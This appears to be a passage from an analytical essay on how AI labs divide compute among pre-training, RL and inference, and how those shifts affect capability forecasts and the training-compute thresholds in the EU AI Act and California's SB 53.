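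**A larger pre-training run becomes worthwhile.** Pre-training's number doubles to 180, perhaps because the lab has found better data. Pre-training should get about 16 more blocks on average over the year, most of them from serving. But if the extra work is a single four-month run, it needs about 48 more blocks for those four months, almost half of the lab's chips.

The lab can free at most 20 of these blocks by postponing RL, which has to wait for the new base model anyway. It could also rent scattered chips to serve its customers and use its own tightly linked cluster for the run. The bill for short-term compute would then look like a cost of meeting demand, even though the lab rented the chips to make room for pre-training. If the lab can do neither, it has to choose a smaller run or a longer one. If the new model is larger, each token takes more compute to serve, so the lab will probably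 need to move chips back to customers after the release.

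## What a shift changes for forecasts and for rules based on training compute

A lab that moves chips from pre-training to RL, experiments or inference can improve its models without a larger training run. Many forecasters and several legislatures have treated the size of the training run as a guide to what a model can do, and that guide becomes less reliable as labs rely more on other uses of compute.

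### Forecasts based on training compute

Training compute was a convenient measure because, as Ord points out, models gained new abilities fairly predictably as developers added compute and data. Training compute also grew at a steady rate, and outsiders could estimate it. A forecaster could extend the trend to a future year and ask what a model trained with that much compute could do.

A forecaster who judged models by training compute would have expected GPT-5 to be weaker than GPT-4.5, which took about five times as much, but RL made GPT-5 stronger at work such as programming. Such a forecast also misses the effect of experiments, which don't add to the compute of the final training run but help the developer get more from it. For example, five changes to a model's design that each raise compute efficiency by 20% together make a run as effective as one about 2.5 times its size.

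A forecaster can also make the opposite mistake. If they credit growth in training compute with all the progress made during the two years in which RL and long reasoning arrived, they will expect too much from the next increase.

### Converting inference into training compute

One way to repair the yardstick is to convert inference into an equivalent amount of training. Ord has suggested this rule of thumb:

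effective orders of magnitude = orders of magnitude of pre-training + 0.7 × orders of magnitude of inference

Suppose a developer pre-trains a model with 10^25 FLOP, then lets it use 100 times as much compute on each task. Those two orders of magnitude of inference compute are equivalent to 1.4 orders of magnitude of pre-training compute, so the model should perform like one pre-trained with about 2.5 × 10^26 FLOP that uses no extra inference compute. When pre-training compute was growing fivefold a year, that 25-fold increase took two years. A forecaster who looked only at training compute would not have predicted the improvement.

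The 0.7 is within the range Ord gives elsewhere, where ten times more inference is worth 3 to 10 times more pre-training. It also fits Ruiloba Portilla's estimate that saving one order of magnitude of training compute takes about 1.4 orders of magnitude more inference compute, since 1 divided by 1.4 is about 0.7.

Ord warns against relying too much on such formulas. The value of extra inference depends on the task. Users can spend 1,000 times more on a hard mathematics problem than on an easy question, whereas a larger pre-training run raises the cost of answering both. The cost also moves from the developer's training budget to each use of the model. If an answer costs one cent, using 100 times more inference raises the cost of a billion answers from $10 million to $1 billion.

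The formula also has no upper limit. Ord gives the example of a model trained with 10^24 FLOP that uses 10,000 times more inference to perform like one trained with 10^27. Ruiloba Portilla doubts that inference can be scaled that far, because scores levelled off beyond some number of tokens for models from every release period. That number generally grew over time, so a forecaster would have to keep updating the limit as well as the 0.7.

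### Gains that labs can make only once

Some of the recent progress may be impossible to repeat. Labs at first spent very little on RL and long reasoning, so they could increase both enormously without spending much more in total. Once RL and long reasoning take a large share of the budget, spending on them can grow only about as fast as the budget does.

Suppose a lab's training budget grows fourfold a year, and RL's share of it rises from 1% to 50% in one year. RL compute then grows 200-fold that year, or 2.3 orders of magnitude. If the share stays at 50% the next year, RL compute grows only fourfold, or 0.6 orders of magnitude. If every tenfold increase in RL compute improves the model by the same amount, the yearly gain from RL falls by about three-quarters. Raising RL's share again, from 50% to 90%, would multiply RL compute by only a further 1.8 and leave 10% of the budget for pre-training.

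Long reasoning has the same problem. A lab that lengthens its answers from 500 tokens to 15,000 uses 30 times as many tokens per answer. The answers may still be cheap, but another 30-fold increase would take them to 450,000 tokens. If the lab's serving compute grows fourfold a year and the number of tasks doubles, the lab can only double the compute per task each year. More efficient models loosen this limit because they use less compute per token.

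The argument's arithmetic is sound, but the slowdown it implies is milder than it may seem. In the year when RL's share jumps to 50%, pre-training compute only doubles, because its share halves. Afterwards, pre-training and RL compute both grow fourfold a year. Progress from added compute would then be slower than during the jump, but there is no reason for it to be slower than before the jump.

The calculation also leaves out better methods, which can raise the gain from each tenfold increase in RL compute, and better base models, which give RL more to build on. The argument is therefore a much stronger forecast of RL compute than of what models will be able to do.

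### How long total compute can keep quadrupling

The fourfold growth in this example can't last long either. Epoch AI calculates that if OpenAI and Anthropic keep quadrupling their compute every year while the world's supply triples, they will have about 80% of it within five years. After that, their compute can grow only as fast as the world's supply.

Capital spending on AI chips and data centres was already approaching $1 trillion a year in 2026. That is almost 1% of world output, and it takes most of the operating profits of the large cloud companies that lead the construction. Chips have become about 30% more cost-effective each year, so quadrupling compute each year would require spending to more than double annually. Even if spending only doubled each year from $1 trillion in 2027, it would reach $8 trillion in 2030, or almost 8% of today's world output. Epoch AI considers such growth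 feasible only if AI dramatically speeds up the economy.

Progress would continue even if spending stayed flat, because companies would keep adding chips. Suppose the world's stock of AI computing power has just tripled and spending then stays the same, with chips improving by 30% a year and none wearing out. The stock would grow 1.9-fold in the first year, 1.6-fold in the second and almost 9-fold over five years. If it quadrupled every year instead, it would grow 1,000-fold over the same period. A long-range forecast therefore depends far more on whether investment keeps rising than on how labs divide their chips between pre-training and RL.

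### What the laws count

Legislators adopted training compute for much the same reasons as forecasters. Under the European Union's AI Act, a model is presumed to have "high impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold or learning that the model will meet it. The developer must then test the model, reduce serious risks, report incidents and protect the model from theft. It can argue that the model is less capable than the presumption implies. The Commission can apply the same duties to a model below the threshold if it is as capable as the most advanced models.

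California's SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), uses a threshold of 10^26 operations. Developers above it must publish a report when they release a new model and tell the state about critical safety incidents. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks.

Non-binding guidelines from the European Commission (2025) detail what counts towards the EU threshold. California's list of what counts is much shorter.

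| Use of compute | EU guidelines | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training and fine-tuning | Included | Included |
| RL | Not named, but apparently included | Included |
| Synthetic data that the developer keeps private | Included | Not mentioned |
| Synthetic data available to the public | Excluded | Not mentioned |
| Training a larger model to teach this one | Excluded | Not mentioned |
| Training a separate model to score RL attempts | Excluded | Not mentioned |
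| Safety tests and failed experiments | Excluded | Not mentioned |

The EU guidelines don't mention RL, but the Commission's general rule is to count all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities, especially compute that contributes directly to parameter updates. That clearly covers RL updates, and almost certainly rollouts too, since the model learns from them. Neither law counts the compute used to serve customers.

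These rules can make a large difference as training changes. Pre-training Beam took about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, a third of the EU threshold. Its RL used about 1.7 times as many GPUs for about as long. If the chips were the same type and equally busy, the total would be about 9 × 10^24 FLOP, though chips are unlikely to be as busy during RL. The Commission accepts estimates accurate to within 30%, so an acceptable estimate for such a model could fall on either side of the threshold.

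Generating synthetic data could also push a model over a compute threshold. Under the EU guidelines, a developer that generates 100 samples and trains on the best ten has to count the compute used to generate all 100. A model with 100 billion active parameters uses 2 × 10^24 FLOP to generate 10 trillion tokens, which is a fifth of the EU threshold. It is unclear whether any of this compute counts under SB 53.

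The EU rules still have a gap where a large model is used to teach a small one. If Anthropic used Claude 3.5 Opus to generate private training data for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, as SemiAnalysis reported, the compute used to generate that data would count towards Sonnet's total. The much larger amount of compute used to train Opus probably would not, under the exclusion for teacher models. A lab could therefore keep its largest model for internal use and sell a smaller one that has much of the larger one's ability but falls below the compute threshold.

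Heavier RL also changes who has to comply. In the EU, a company that modifies another developer's model takes on some of the original developer's duties if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. Few companies would have reached that threshold when RL used 1% as much compute as pre-training. A company that adds 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP of RL to an open model trained with 3 × 10^24 FLOP would exceed it.

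### If the extra inference serves customers

Ord considers two extreme cases, in which labs put nearly all of their additional compute into either serving customers or training. He expects real labs to do some of both.

In the first case, base models improve slowly and new abilities come from using more inference compute on each task. The chips that trained a model could then run fewer copies of it when training ends. Dario Amodei has estimated that they could normally run millions. If each task needs 100 times more inference, chips that could have run a million copies can run only 10,000. The first AI systems to match people at a job might even cost more than the people. Governments and safety researchers would then have some time to study these systems before they spread through the economy. That time might be short, because if prices fell 13-fold a year, the rate Roodman and Bye measured,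 a hundredfold cost premium would disappear in less than two years.

Access would become less equal. A student and a bank get much the same AI when every answer costs about the same. If a better answer costs 100 times more, the bank can buy it but the student probably can't. Ord notes that by 2025 OpenAI was charging ten times more for access to the version of its models that used the most inference.

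A shift towards inference would make stolen or freely published models less valuable to large businesses. Suppose a model costs $500 million to train and $5 billion a year to run for millions of users. Someone who steals it saves the $500 million but still has to pay the $5 billion a year. A terrorist group that wants help with one biological weapon needs only a few good answers, so it could afford a great deal of inference for each. Heavy inference could therefore make theft less profitable while increasing the number of models that would be dangerous if such a group obtained them.

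Governments would also find it harder to track AI development, because inference, unlike pre-training, doesn't need one large site. Ord expects this to weaken chip export controls, data-centre monitoring and rules that require cloud companies to identify their customers.

### If the extra inference goes into training

Labs could instead use large amounts of inference to make better training data for the next base model. Training compute would then grow quickly again, and thresholds would work much as before.

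A more ambitious version repeats the process many times. DeepMind did this with AlphaGo Zero, a program that taught itself the board game Go. The program's neural network suggested moves, and a search that looked many moves ahead used these suggestions to find much stronger ones. DeepMind then trained the network to choose the stronger moves without the search, added the search to the improved network, and repeated the cycle. After 36 hours the program had overtaken the version of AlphaGo that beat the champion Lee Sedol. After 40 days the network could play at a professional level without the search.

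If this worked for language models, each round would turn compute-heavy reasoning into quick answers, and a lab might finish many rounds in the time between two pre-training runs. It may not work, because most office work doesn't have a clear winner as Go does. Ord wrote in October 2025 that no lab was known to have done it successfully with language models. Ruiloba Portilla finds that the conditions for it are in place, since the cost of running a broad set of AI tests has fallen by a median of 73-fold a year, but can't tell from public data whether any lab is doing it.

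The main danger in this case is that a lab could secretly make its best model far more capable, and policymakers would then face a sudden jump in capability when the lab released it. The thresholds would still cover the model, because the compute would mostly count as training.

The two laws deal with this differently. The European Commission expects a developer to give notice as soon as it knows its model will pass the threshold. It also counts some internal uses as placing a model on the market, such as processes essential to a service the company sells. Ord's claim that EU oversight begins only when a company puts the model on the EU market is therefore a little too simple. However, a model that does nothing except help build the next model could still escape oversight.

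California covers internal use more directly. A large developer must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of its models, normally every three months. These summaries are exempt from public records requests, so officials might learn about a powerful internal model that the public doesn't know about.

### Changing the thresholds or keeping them

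The simplest change would be a new compute threshold, but the main pressure is to raise it, which does nothing about inference. *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that France and Germany wanted a higher EU threshold to reduce the burden on local companies. *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (LexisNexis, 2026) listed a review of the threshold among the Commission's priorities for 2026. But *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that the Commission had still not committed to a change by April, when tens of models were expected to pass 10^25 FLOP within months. A higher threshold would exclude models that are no longer near the frontier, but it would also exclude more small models that become powerful with heavy inference.

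Ord suggests adding a second, lower threshold for models trained to make good use of long reasoning. The law could cover every model above 10^26 FLOP and any of these models above 10^24. Regulators would then have to decide what counts as such training. Since most new models now reason at length, the lower threshold might become the only one that matters.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants an international halt to the development of superintelligence, would set a separate limit for post-training. According to Ruiloba Portilla, its plan would prohibit training runs above 10^24 FLOP and post-training above 10^23 FLOP. This would stop a developer from improving an existing model with a very large RL run, but it wouldn't limit inference after release.

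Adding customers' inference to the total would be harder. Ord points out that thresholds are meant to identify dangerous models, but whether a model crossed this one would depend on how each customer used it. The same model could be below the threshold for one customer and above it for another.

Regulators could instead test what models can do when given a large inference budget. This deals with the problem most directly, and Ord notes that the EU's code of practice already requires developers to take inference into account. The EU could also use such tests to bring smaller models under the stricter rules, but California couldn't without changing SB 53. Testing is slow and expensive, though, and a result with 10 million tokens may not hold at 100 million. Regulators could also regulate companies instead of models, which would cover secret internal systems too. SB 53 already does this in part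 through its revenue test.

All these options are easier to apply once there are fewer models to consider, and training compute is still a reasonably good way to narrow them down. Ruiloba Portilla found that models trained with more compute scored higher at any given inference budget. Part of that pattern may be circular, because Epoch AI inferred some of its estimates of training compute from test scores. This objection applies less to a comparison of two open models that OpenAI released together. The larger one, gpt-oss-120b, was trained with about nine times as much compute as gpt-oss-20b and scored higher throughout. It also gained about five times as much from extra inference on a test of scientific programming, although the smaller model gained more on another test.

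California's Department of Technology must review the law's definitions by 1 January 2027 and every year after that. It must consider whether developers can tell before training that the law will apply to them, and whether outsiders can verify this. Training compute meets both criteria better than inference compute, which a customer can increase a thousandfold after the model's release.
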